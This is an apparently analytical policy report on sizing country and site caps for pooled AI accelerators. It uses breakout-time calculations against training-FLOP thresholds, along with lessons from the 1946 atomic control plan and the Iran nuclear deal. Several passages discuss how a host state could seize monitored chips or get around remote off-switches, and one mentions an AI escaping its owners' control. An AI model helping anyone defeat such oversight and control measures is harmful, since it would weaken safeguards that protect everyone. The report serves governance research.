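# Country and site caps on pooled AI accelerators, set against training thresholds

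## Pooled accelerators and the risk that a host seizes them

An AI accelerator is a computer chip made for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, mostly multiplications and additions. Researchers often compare other accelerators with one model, Nvidia's H100. Data centres hold accelerators by the thousand, and companies use them both to build AI systems and to run them for customers. Some proposed international agreements would put most of the world's accelerators in facilities under foreign inspection, so that no country could secretly build a system that the others consider too dangerous. The government of a country hosting such a facility could still seize it, expel the inspectors and openly start the forbidden work.

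A cap on the accelerators that one country or site may hold would limit how far a host government that seized them could get before other states stopped it. Writing on these agreements has covered how to find and monitor accelerators in much more detail than how many any one country should have. Neither of the two designs described below sets a number for the cap.

### Why agreements count computing power

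Developers build an AI model in a training run. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers, hundreds of billions or more in the biggest systems. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Each step of arithmetic is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. People write these totals as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. The speed of an accelerator is the number of FLOP it performs per second.

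An agreement might well allow inference (running a finished model), since that is how people use the AI they already have, while forbidding large training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race towards AI far more capable than humans, has studied how inspectors might tell the two apart. According to MIRI's *Summary* of that research on verification, most chips that run AI can also train it. So a pool of accelerators that exists for harmless purposes is also a stock of training capacity.

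Governments would ideally limit what a model can do, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prefer to limit that directly. It counts FLOP instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. FLOP is a useful proxy because the largest training runs have tended to produce the most capable models, but it is imperfect because better algorithms also raise capability without extra hardware.

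The other, practical reason is that accelerators are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues, and only ASML makes the lithography machines those chips require. Accelerators also draw a lot of electricity. One H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling (this report's arithmetic). A government would find a site that size far harder to hide than a file of code.

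Accelerators differ in speed, so agreements usually count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. The MIRI draft sets this at 990 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format, so a chip that ran twice as fast would count as two. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter in training. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider raw speed more important overall.

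### Who would own, guard and host the accelerators

The MIRI draft, dated November 2025, is a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, where each member would have a veto. Other countries would join later. Parties would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. To make the limits enforceable, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government has declared to the coalition's technical body. The definition of a cluster depends on networking and, under a change that MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains, on memory.

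The draft calls this "consolidation", though fewer accelerators would move than the word suggests. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are and keep running existing models, provided that the coalition could secure and monitor them. Clusters below 1,000 would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. The parties would have 120 days to locate, list and consolidate everything above the 16-chip line, although, according to an appendix, finding the smallest clusters might take two years. Once a government had registered its accelerators, any transfer would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

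Governments would not have to buy the accelerators. A company could keep them in its own building, under its own name, as long as it accepted oversight. This would include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. Military and intelligence sites might admit fewer foreigners. On the first day, domestic and international staff would go to the biggest data centres to stop anyone smuggling hardware out, but the draft does not equip them to hold a building against the host's army. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has notes to an earlier version of the treaty. In those notes, the domestic government and an international agency oversee a large data centre, so one of the two overseers is the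 party most able to seize it.

Each party would host its own accelerators, so the United States and China would presumably begin with very large holdings. The draft caps neither. Its closest provision lets the Executive Council limit the world's annual production of accelerators, which Scher and colleagues include to prevent a build-up that would allow a quick dash for superintelligence. That limit would not change how existing accelerators are distributed. If a country has too many facilities to monitor, the technical body may require it to gather its accelerators into fewer, larger sites.

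A more centralised design goes much further. Its proponents want an international organisation to concentrate most of the computing power used to train and run advanced AI in a few secure places, starting with the largest existing training centres and perhaps merging them over time. The organisation would track new accelerators from the factory to the approved sites, run the most advanced systems itself, and cut off members that broke the rules. As trust grew, states would regain control of some of the capacity for approved uses, possibly under quotas based on population and need.

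Legal title plays little part in this second design, which depends on who can switch the machines off. The proponents deliberately spread that power, so that a minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could trigger remote off-switches. The largest clusters might also contain devices for destroying them. The sites would be far from cities, so that a state with suitable missiles could hit one as a last resort without killing many people. The proponents grant that if a host broke away and kept the hardware on its territory, the organisation's power to deny access would be worthless, leaving only the off-switches and the missiles.

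The two designs differ a good deal in the number of sites and in who runs them, but these differences matter less for the risk of seizure by a national government. Ten data centres in one country are all within reach of the same police and army, so what a government could seize depends mainly on the total on its territory. Gathering the accelerators into fewer buildings makes them easier to watch, bomb or disable without changing that total. Scher and colleagues mention moving important infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. That would take the accelerators away from the most powerful states, but it would give some other government the chance to seize them.

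### Seizure compared with covert cheating

A host is a state with part of the pool on its territory. A host seizes those accelerators when it takes control of them and uses them in breach of the agreement.

Most of the measures in the MIRI draft address a different problem, covert cheating. A government might hide accelerators in an undeclared building, or train a forbidden model on declared ones while passing the work off as inference. To detect this, the coalition would have sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews, whistleblowers and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. A government that needed months of secrecy would have to evade all of these the whole time, and a reasonable chance of discovery may be enough to deter it.

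If a government seizes a data centre, its soldiers escort the inspectors out and the cameras go dark, so the other parties know within minutes or hours that something is badly wrong. Monitoring can alert them to the seizure but cannot stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for catching covert violations "do not prevent overt violations", for which the coalition relies on export controls and enforcement. Enforcement could mean sanctions, sabotage by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, military strikes on the hardware.

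Private ownership would do little to prevent seizure. A government that can order a company to declare its accelerators can also order it to hand them over, and the company's staff are subject to that government's laws. The draft lets a state withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during those months the state must remove its covered clusters from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. A state intent on seizure would not comply. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions.

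A reliable off-switch would leave a host that seized a data centre with chips it could not run. The draft allows for remote deactivation, and Scher and colleagues also discuss killswitches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's clusters, or a licensing scheme under which new accelerators stop running unless several countries keep approving them. But the host has physical possession of the hardware and can spend as long as it likes preparing to seize it. Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably get around remote controls built with present technology, and they use an estimate of two to five years for developing mechanisms that could withstand competent states. That estimate assumes states that cheat covertly and would face serious consequences if caught, and a host willing to seize the chips openly would be harder to stop. A cap does not depend on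 the security of the chips, which seems to be the best argument for having one even in an agreement that also uses off-switches.

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that leaving accelerators in existence is too risky, because a country could decide to flout the agreement and finish a training run quickly. They note that if the parties scrapped the accelerators and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer to keep the hardware because people get value from running existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough to stop rogue states. That optimism seems more justified for a small country with one modest data centre than for the two states that would hold the most accelerators and also sit on the Executive Council. It also assumes that enforcement would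 arrive before the training run ended, which can partly be checked by calculation. Caps are a middle course between scrapping the accelerators and leaving all of them where they are.

### How long a seized pool would need

The length of a training run follows from its size and from the hardware:

time = threshold ÷ (number of accelerators × usable rate of each)

The threshold is the number of FLOP above which the parties treat a run as dangerous. The usable rate is the speed an accelerator sustains in real work, which is lower than its advertised speed. In a seizure, the breakout time runs from the moment the host takes over to the end of a run that reaches the threshold. (Scher and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the time between starting to pursue superintelligence and achieving it.) The formula covers only the time the machines spend on the run, so any delay before the forbidden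 run starts adds to the breakout time.

MIRI's worked example assumes 16 H100s training in an 8-bit number format at 50% utilisation, settings that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and about twice as many in 8-bit, because shorter numbers take less work. The draft's counting rule still treats an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so at 50% utilisation each H100 delivers about 990 trillion (9.9 × 10^14) FLOP per second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP per day (this report's own arithmetic).

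Sixteen of them deliver about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per day. A run of 10^22 FLOP therefore takes 7.3 days and a run of 10^24 takes 731 days, both matching the figures in the MIRI draft. This helps explain the 16-chip line. Somebody with an unmonitored cluster just under the line could reach the lower threshold in about a week, but would need two years to reach the forbidden one.

Scher and colleagues do the same calculation for clusters of other sizes. The table below gives their results, with the shortest times converted into minutes and hours.

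| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The draft treats clusters of 10,000 or more as the easy cases because they are the simplest to find and can usually stay in place, but they pose a greater risk than smaller clusters if a host government seizes them. On these numbers, a government that took over a data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the draft's prohibited threshold in an afternoon, and one that took over 1,000 could do so in less than two weeks.

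The same relation gives a cap when solved for the number of accelerators instead of the time. Dividing the threshold by the usable rate per accelerator and by the number of days other states need to respond gives the largest holding that cannot finish the run before they act.

The formula assumes that every seized accelerator works on one run, with no loss of efficiency as the cluster grows. Real clusters lose some speed to communication between chips and to hardware failures, so a hastily organised crew might achieve less than 50% utilisation. A host that had to train in 16-bit at 50% utilisation would get half the rate, and every time in the table would double. An optimistic rate leads to a more cautious cap, because it makes the host faster than it is likely to be. Assuming that the host uses only what it seized makes the cap less cautious, since any accelerators it had kept outside the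 pool would shorten the run.

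## Two standards for a safe share: a time limit or a balance among hosts

A cap calculated from a response time assumes that it is meant to gain time. The Americans who drew up the first detailed plan for international control of atomic energy, in 1946, relied mainly on a balance among hosts. They wanted the major powers to have similar nuclear plants on their soil, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would gain no advantage over the others.

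Under the time standard, a host's share of the pool is safe if other states could stop a training run on the seized accelerators before it reaches the threshold. This gives an absolute limit, a number of H100-equivalents that does not depend on the pool's size. Under the balance standard, a share is safe if seizing it would give the host no advantage, because other hosts hold comparable accelerators. This gives a relative limit, such as an equal fraction for each host. United States export rules have also used percentages.

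A distribution can meet one standard and badly fail the other. If ten countries each hosted 100,000 H100-equivalents, no host would have an advantage, but any of them could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours. If one country hosted 300 and the others had none, that country would need about 39 days to pass the limit (this report's arithmetic). That is slow enough to meet the time standard if other states can act within a month, but they would have no accelerators of their own.

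### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials knew that this monopoly would not last. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control. Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a history written for Congress, that the committee took technical advice from a board led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In March 1946 the State Department released the result, which became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

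The board did not believe that inspectors alone could enforce a ban on atomic weapons while each country ran its own dangerous plants. It proposed that a United Nations Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, and own and operate every plant that could make bomb material. Countries and companies could still do what the board considered safe, such as running small research reactors on fuel leased from the Authority in a form unsuitable for bombs. Inspectors would not need to judge anyone's motives, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation.

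The Authority's plants would still be on some nation's territory, so the board expected that the charter would need "a systematic plan" for locating plants and stockpiles to keep a strategic balance among nations. It wanted protection in case the United Nations or the Authority collapsed, or one nation suddenly seized the plants and stockpiles within its borders. In 1946 Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States, and other nations could rely only on its peaceful purposes or on secret programmes of their own. The board thought they would feel safer once the Authority ran similar plants inside their borders.

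The board did not expect the Authority to defend its plants. A United Nations guard might be desirable, but it could be "little more than a token" against the forces of the surrounding country. The board relied instead on the fact that if one nation seized the plants on its soil, other nations would have similar plants on theirs. It therefore wanted the dangerous plants allotted to countries on strategic grounds, even though they would also produce useful power. A government could choose the site within its borders only after the Authority had allotted it a plant. A plan to balance accelerators among countries would face the same conflict between strategy and economics, since companies tend to build data centres where electricity is available and cheap.

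The plan relied on time as a second line of protection. The board wanted the Authority to keep stockpiles small, hold material in low concentrations where practicable, and choose the least dangerous plant designs. It then estimated that a country would need "a year or more" after a seizure to produce enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. The seizure would be an obvious warning to other countries, which would have that time to prepare. Later estimates for Iran also came to one year, but they were for making the material for a single bomb, not for producing a militarily important arsenal.

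The board left the shares to the people who would negotiate the charter. It asked how to prevent stockpiles from becoming unduly large in one nation and small in another, but said only that it believed practical answers could be found. It also accepted that balance would come last. The American plants would stay where they were throughout the transition, and the board pointed out that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during that time. A pool of accelerators would also start out unbalanced, in favour of the United States and China.

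### Why governments never adopted it

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority and added enforcement. He listed violations that would be punished, such as possessing an atomic bomb, and proposed that no country could veto the penalties in the Security Council. Once the authority was in place, countries would stop making bombs and destroy those they had.

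Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then set up a system of control. He opposed any weakening of the veto. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The Soviet plan required Washington to give up its bombs before it had a working control system, while the American plan required Moscow to open its nuclear industry to an international body while the Americans were still armed.

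Ten of the twelve members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan at the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the commission's reports in 1948, and the General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, after the first Soviet bomb test. Wu groups the disputes under international ownership versus inspection, the stages of the transition, and sanctions without a veto. The promise of an eventual balance could do little to settle the dispute over the stages, because the balance would exist only once the stages were complete.

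The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had foreseen the trouble over enforcement in a memorandum of early 1946. They considered sanctions as vital as inspection and doubted that the United Nations could apply them because of the veto. They expected that the remaining nations would have to consult and agree immediately, after the United Nations system had already broken down. They also estimated that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years to make atomic explosives with outside help, and 15 to 20 years without it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but it had not started from scratch, having worked on the problem during the war with the help of espionage. Such estimates of time are uncertain, and the reliability of a time limit depends on how much the parties know about any head start.

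### Iran's one-year limit

The clearest case of limits based on a breakout time is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Its other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Here, breakout time means the time a country would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and weapon-grade material contains 90% or more. Centrifuges raise the percentage in steps, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The JCPOA restricted the size and enrichment level of the enriched uranium stockpile, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges. Breakout time depends on all four, according to JINSA (2022), an American advocacy group that criticised the deal.

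The negotiators first chose the breakout time they wanted. Secretary of State John Kerry said in October 2014 that the goal was at least a year, which would give the United States and its partners "the opportunity to respond" (quoted in Iran Watch's *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*). When the parties announced a framework in April 2015, the White House assessed the existing breakout time at two to three months. Under the framework, Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all first-generation, and enrich with only 5,060 of them for ten years. For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep only 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, down from about 10,000 kg. According to the United States Institute of Peace, these limits were intended to keep the breakout time at one year or more for at least ten years.

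The one-year figure follows from an estimate by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that works against nuclear proliferation. Making one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,000 SWU, and Iran's first-generation machines had averaged about 0.79 SWU a year each. So 5,060 machines deliver about 4,000 SWU (5,060 × 0.79) in a year, enough for one bomb. The calculation for a training run is the same, with accelerators in place of centrifuges and FLOP in place of separative work.

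The stockpile limit mattered as much as the centrifuge limit, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done once it is low-enriched. Starting from 1,053 kg of uranium gas at 3.5%, Iran would have needed only about 955 SWU more. The Wisconsin Project gave these estimates for both starting points.

| Centrifuges | From natural uranium | From low-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
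| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 6,104 (allowed to be installed) | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 5,060 (allowed to enrich) | 12 months | 2.9 months |

In November 2015 Iran had 8,306 kg of low-enriched uranium in gas form, enough for about seven bombs after further enrichment. With only 300 kg, the stockpile alone would not have been enough for one. A similar problem could arise with accelerators. A host that already had a partly trained model would have done some of the FLOP before the seizure, so its breakout time would be shorter than a limit on hardware alone implies.

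The one-year estimate also depended on assumptions. The Wisconsin Project assumed a bomb core of 16 kg. The Washington Institute used the International Atomic Energy Agency's larger standard quantity, which takes about 5,000 SWU, and assumed that each machine produces up to 1 SWU a year. By this report's arithmetic, combining the two groups' figures gives 9.5 to 15 months for the same 5,060 centrifuges.

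Another dispute concerned the roughly 14,000 surplus centrifuges that Iran could keep as spares. Alan Kuperman, a critic of the deal, called the idea that Iran would leave them idle in a breakout "laughable". A Brookings post conceded that Iran would use them, but argued that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of machines would take considerable time, and that the Obama administration had counted on this delay. For a host with accelerators in storage, the delay would depend on how quickly it could install, power and network them.

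Critics also questioned whether a year was long enough. Iran Watch held that new sanctions would take longer than that to work, so the limit implied a threat of force. A participant in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-677* likewise thought a year's warning would probably leave only a military option. *The Iran Time Bomb*, an opinion article reposted by the Bahraini research centre Derasat, raised the concern that officials would first have to validate any evidence of a violation. These objections are about how fast governments act, which engineers cannot calculate, and do not dispute the centrifuge arithmetic.

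### What happened when Iran passed the limits

Even with full compliance, the deal would have kept Iran's breakout time at a year for only a decade. After seeing Iran's confidential plan for later years, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would be four months in the deal's thirteenth year, because Iran would be installing better centrifuges.

The limits lasted a much shorter time than that. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and from May 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. By June 2020 it had more than 6,100 first-generation centrifuges enriching, several hundred advanced ones, and 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5%. Estimates of its breakout time then ranged from three to six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates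 in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Iran had told the inspectors of each step in advance and said that it would return to compliance if it got sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association stressed that breakout time measures capacity, not intent, and that former American officials estimated that turning the material into a weapon would take about another year. AI offers less of this extra time, because a finished model is software and needs only some adjustment, not a factory, before its owner can use it well.

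By the summer of 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which could have been enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Most of the work of reaching weapon grade was already done, since enriching to 20% takes about 90% of the effort. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, European governments triggered the return of United Nations sanctions, and in October 2025 Iran declared the deal over, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026).

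A second war began on 28 February 2026 and included further strikes on nuclear facilities. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance (*UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). In mid-November inspectors still could not establish the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium (*Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, The Business Times, 2026). Without that information, nobody outside Iran can calculate a reliable breakout time.

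So the other states did respond, with force, before Iran had produced any known weapon. But the strikes led Iran to shut out the inspectors, and the time standard depends on the inspectors' counts. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action. A government that hosts accelerators could reach a similar conclusion about a registry listing the address and size of each of its data centres.

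### Balance when one model could harm everyone

Whether a balance among hosts protects anyone depends on what the parties fear. If they fear that one country will use advanced AI to dominate the others, the reasoning of 1946 applies fairly well. A state that seized the accelerators it hosts would know that its rivals could seize theirs, and might expect to gain little.

Scher and colleagues fear something else, an AI so capable that nobody can control it, whichever country builds it. Comparable accelerators in other countries give no protection against that. They could make things worse, because governments unsure of stopping the first run might start their own, creating several dangerous projects instead of one. The prospect of retaliation can influence a government's decision to use atomic weapons, but it can't restrain a model that has escaped its owners' control in the same way, because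 the owners no longer decide what the model does.

Balance needs time even when the only fear is dominance. Call the seizing host's breakout time T. Suppose that the other hosts take a time D to decide on a run of their own, and that together they have k times its computing power. The seizing host finishes after T and the others after D + T/k, so they finish first only if

D < T × (1 − 1/k)

With ten equal hosts and nine of them working together, k is 9. For a training run of 10^24 FLOP, if each host has 100,000 H100-equivalents, T is 2.8 hours and the nine have about two and a half hours to decide and begin. If each has 100, T is 117 days and they have about 104 days (this report's arithmetic). The real margins would be smaller, since the nine would lose efficiency by training one model across several countries. A single rival with an equal share cannot catch up and finishes exactly D later.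 That might be tolerable if D is a few days, but perhaps not if the first country can use its new model to accelerate further work.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. The aim of preventing dominance resembles that of the balance standard, but the proposal falls under the time standard because the sabotage has to succeed before the bid does.

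### What the time standard depends on

A time limit requires the parties to know the threshold. Even for uranium, a known material that can be measured in kilograms, estimates of the amount needed for one bomb run from 7 kg for moderately skilled designers to the agency's standard 25 kg. The equivalent figure for AI is much less certain, because nobody has trained the model that the parties want to prevent. Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now, but advances in AI capabilities or development methods would make it less effective. If the true threshold is a tenth of the agreed one, the breakout time is also a tenth as long.

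The time standard also requires that some state will act. Iran faced two adversaries that were much stronger militarily and willing to bomb it. Other states would find it far harder to use force against the United States or China. Either country could also use its veto on the Executive Council to block a collective decision, much as the Joint Chiefs expected in 1946 would happen with the Security Council veto. A longer breakout time removes neither obstacle. If no state would ever act against a particular host, the time standard allows that host no accelerators, because even a small cluster eventually finishes the run.

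An agreement meant to prevent a model that could endanger everyone therefore has to use the time limit to set the size of the cap. Balance among hosts can still guide how the parties divide the pool under that cap. Governments are unlikely to sign if a rival's share is much larger than their own, and Lilienthal's board was probably right that other countries would feel safer with similar facilities at home.

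## How much computation a dangerous training run takes

A cap meant to limit how quickly a host could complete a dangerous run on seized accelerators depends on how many FLOP the parties treat as dangerous. If a dangerous run takes 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24, a host can hold ten times as many accelerators for the same breakout time. Published proposals for banning training above a threshold differ by a factor of 1,000 on where to set it, so the choice of threshold can easily matter more than any other input.

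### Why nobody can measure the threshold

MIRI writes in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself.

Researchers can estimate how well a bigger model will predict text by training a series of small models, measuring how the error falls as the FLOP increase, and extending the curve. The relationship between error and FLOP is called a scaling law. But nobody has a reliable way to convert a given error into an ability such as running a research project. Test scores also rise with FLOP, so researchers could use them to make the conversion, but only if the tests resembled real work, and MIRI thinks such tests are very hard to design.

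Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks reliable predictions might become possible if an agreement stopped that progress, but the parties would have to choose their threshold before then.

MIRI therefore calls its own numbers a gamble. Governments that adopted them would be betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement. They would also be betting that 10^22 FLOP, below which nobody would check the training, is too little even with algorithms developed illegally since then. Above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would allow only methods on an approved list. The bet on 10^24 FLOP is riskier if a host seizes a site, because the host would have no reason to keep to the list.

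### The case for 10^24 and the objections

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they expect models of that size to be harmless with mid-2025 algorithms, and because they want a buffer against better algorithms. Some strong models of 2025 took a little more, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10^24. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars.

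MIRI had two more reasons for a low threshold. It expected an agreement to take effect one or two years later, and the FLOP needed for a given capability fall about threefold a year or faster. Existing models also seemed close to some of the dangerous abilities, and companies had begun saying they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares the parties to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and ought to brake. A higher threshold would be easier to monitor, since inspectors would notice 100,000 chips sooner than 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight.

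The lower threshold, 10^22, is high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident, and models trained at that size have so far appeared harmless. The coalition's technical body would monitor runs between the two thresholds to see whether algorithms were improving despite a ban on the research, and could then adjust the thresholds.

One objection is that these limits are far too strict. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the proposed ban threshold, and did not cause a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft leaves unmonitored, would need about 1,000 years to repeat it (this report's arithmetic). If the parties set the threshold at the size of that run, every host could hold 500 times as many accelerators.

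Existing models are decent evidence that training with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods of 2025 does not end in disaster, but weak evidence about the same FLOP used with better methods. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, assessments did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had. If so, a more skilled developer could get much more capability from the same FLOP, and Grok 4 does not establish a safe level of computation for other developers.

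Others think the threshold may be too high. A reader commenting on MIRI's post thought it possible to build a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP. One H100 would do that much computation in little more than a day, so no cap on hosts could prevent it. The reader concluded that governments should plan to avoid having to enforce a limit that low, which seems right.

A threshold of 10^24 operations is a defensible starting point for sizing caps. The evidence is also consistent with other values, but setting the threshold too low would mean somewhat fewer accelerators per host, while setting it too high could let a dangerous run finish.

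### Thresholds in law and in other proposals

Governments have chosen higher numbers for a different purpose. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the main ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. A United States executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 until a later administration revoked it. The United Kingdom takes a comparable but less prescriptive approach, without a statute. Another commenter on MIRI's post pointed out that California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26, counting fine-tuning. That commenter suspected that regulators had picked their numbers for political feasibility and not on any analysis of safety.

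The proposal closest to MIRI's ban is in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre. They describe a ban above 10^27 FLOP, compulsory registration above 10^25, and an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve. The table lists these thresholds with the time 100,000 H100-equivalents would need to reach them, which this report calculated using the same usable rate as before.

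| Source of the threshold | FLOP | Effect above it | Time on 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | approval and monitoring | under 2 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | ban | 2.8 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | extra duties | 1.2 days |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | reporting | 11.7 days |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | "frontier model" status | 11.7 days |
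| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | ban | 117 days |

Developers can keep training after they cross one of the legal thresholds, so the EU's 10^25 resembles MIRI's 10^22 threshold more than its 10^24 cap. These laws determine which companies regulators look at, so they are not evidence that runs below 10^25 or 10^26 are safe.

### What developers used in 2025 and 2026

Companies rarely say how large their training runs are, so most figures are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps the main collection. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in its data was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Grok 4 followed at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and was still the largest known run in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold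 a year since 2020.

The estimates vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, within a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, based on the company's remark that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Anthropic gave this some support when it told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that it would not consider this a 10^26 FLOP model, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, "Speculative" because it rests on a guess about how far Anthropic scaled up from an earlier model.

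Newer models have not always taken more FLOP to train. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model.

Public estimates of the compute used to train Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, are guesses based on hardware. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt (2026) first speculated that training took around 10^27 FLOP, then revised this to about 5 × 10^26. Amazon had a cluster of roughly 500,000 Trainium 2 chips, capable of 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP a month at full speed, and Greenblatt supposed that Anthropic used a third of it for three months at about 30% utilisation. A commenter on the same post assumed more hardware and 40% utilisation and got 1.3 × 10^27, which is 2.6 times Greenblatt's revised figure, mostly because of the difference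 in assumed chips. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same model, notes that 10^27 is about what Epoch AI's long-run trend would predict, but it found no reliable estimates for recent models.

There seems to be no public estimate even of that quality for later models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from mid-September to mid-November 2026 rank GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by capability but do not give the size of either training run. There also seems to be no figure for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Our latest work* lists among the models Epoch AI tested in November. Epoch AI's data cannot include a model that its developer has never revealed, such as a secret military one.

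Developing a model from scratch takes more computation than the final training run alone. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted by Transformer, calls such experiments essential before a company commits to a long run. A host without a proven method might therefore need several times the threshold. But a government that seizes a leading company's data centre may also get the training code and some of the staff, so it would be unwise to count on the host wasting much computation.

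Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. With a good method, it could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's, the largest known, in a little over eight days (this report's arithmetic).

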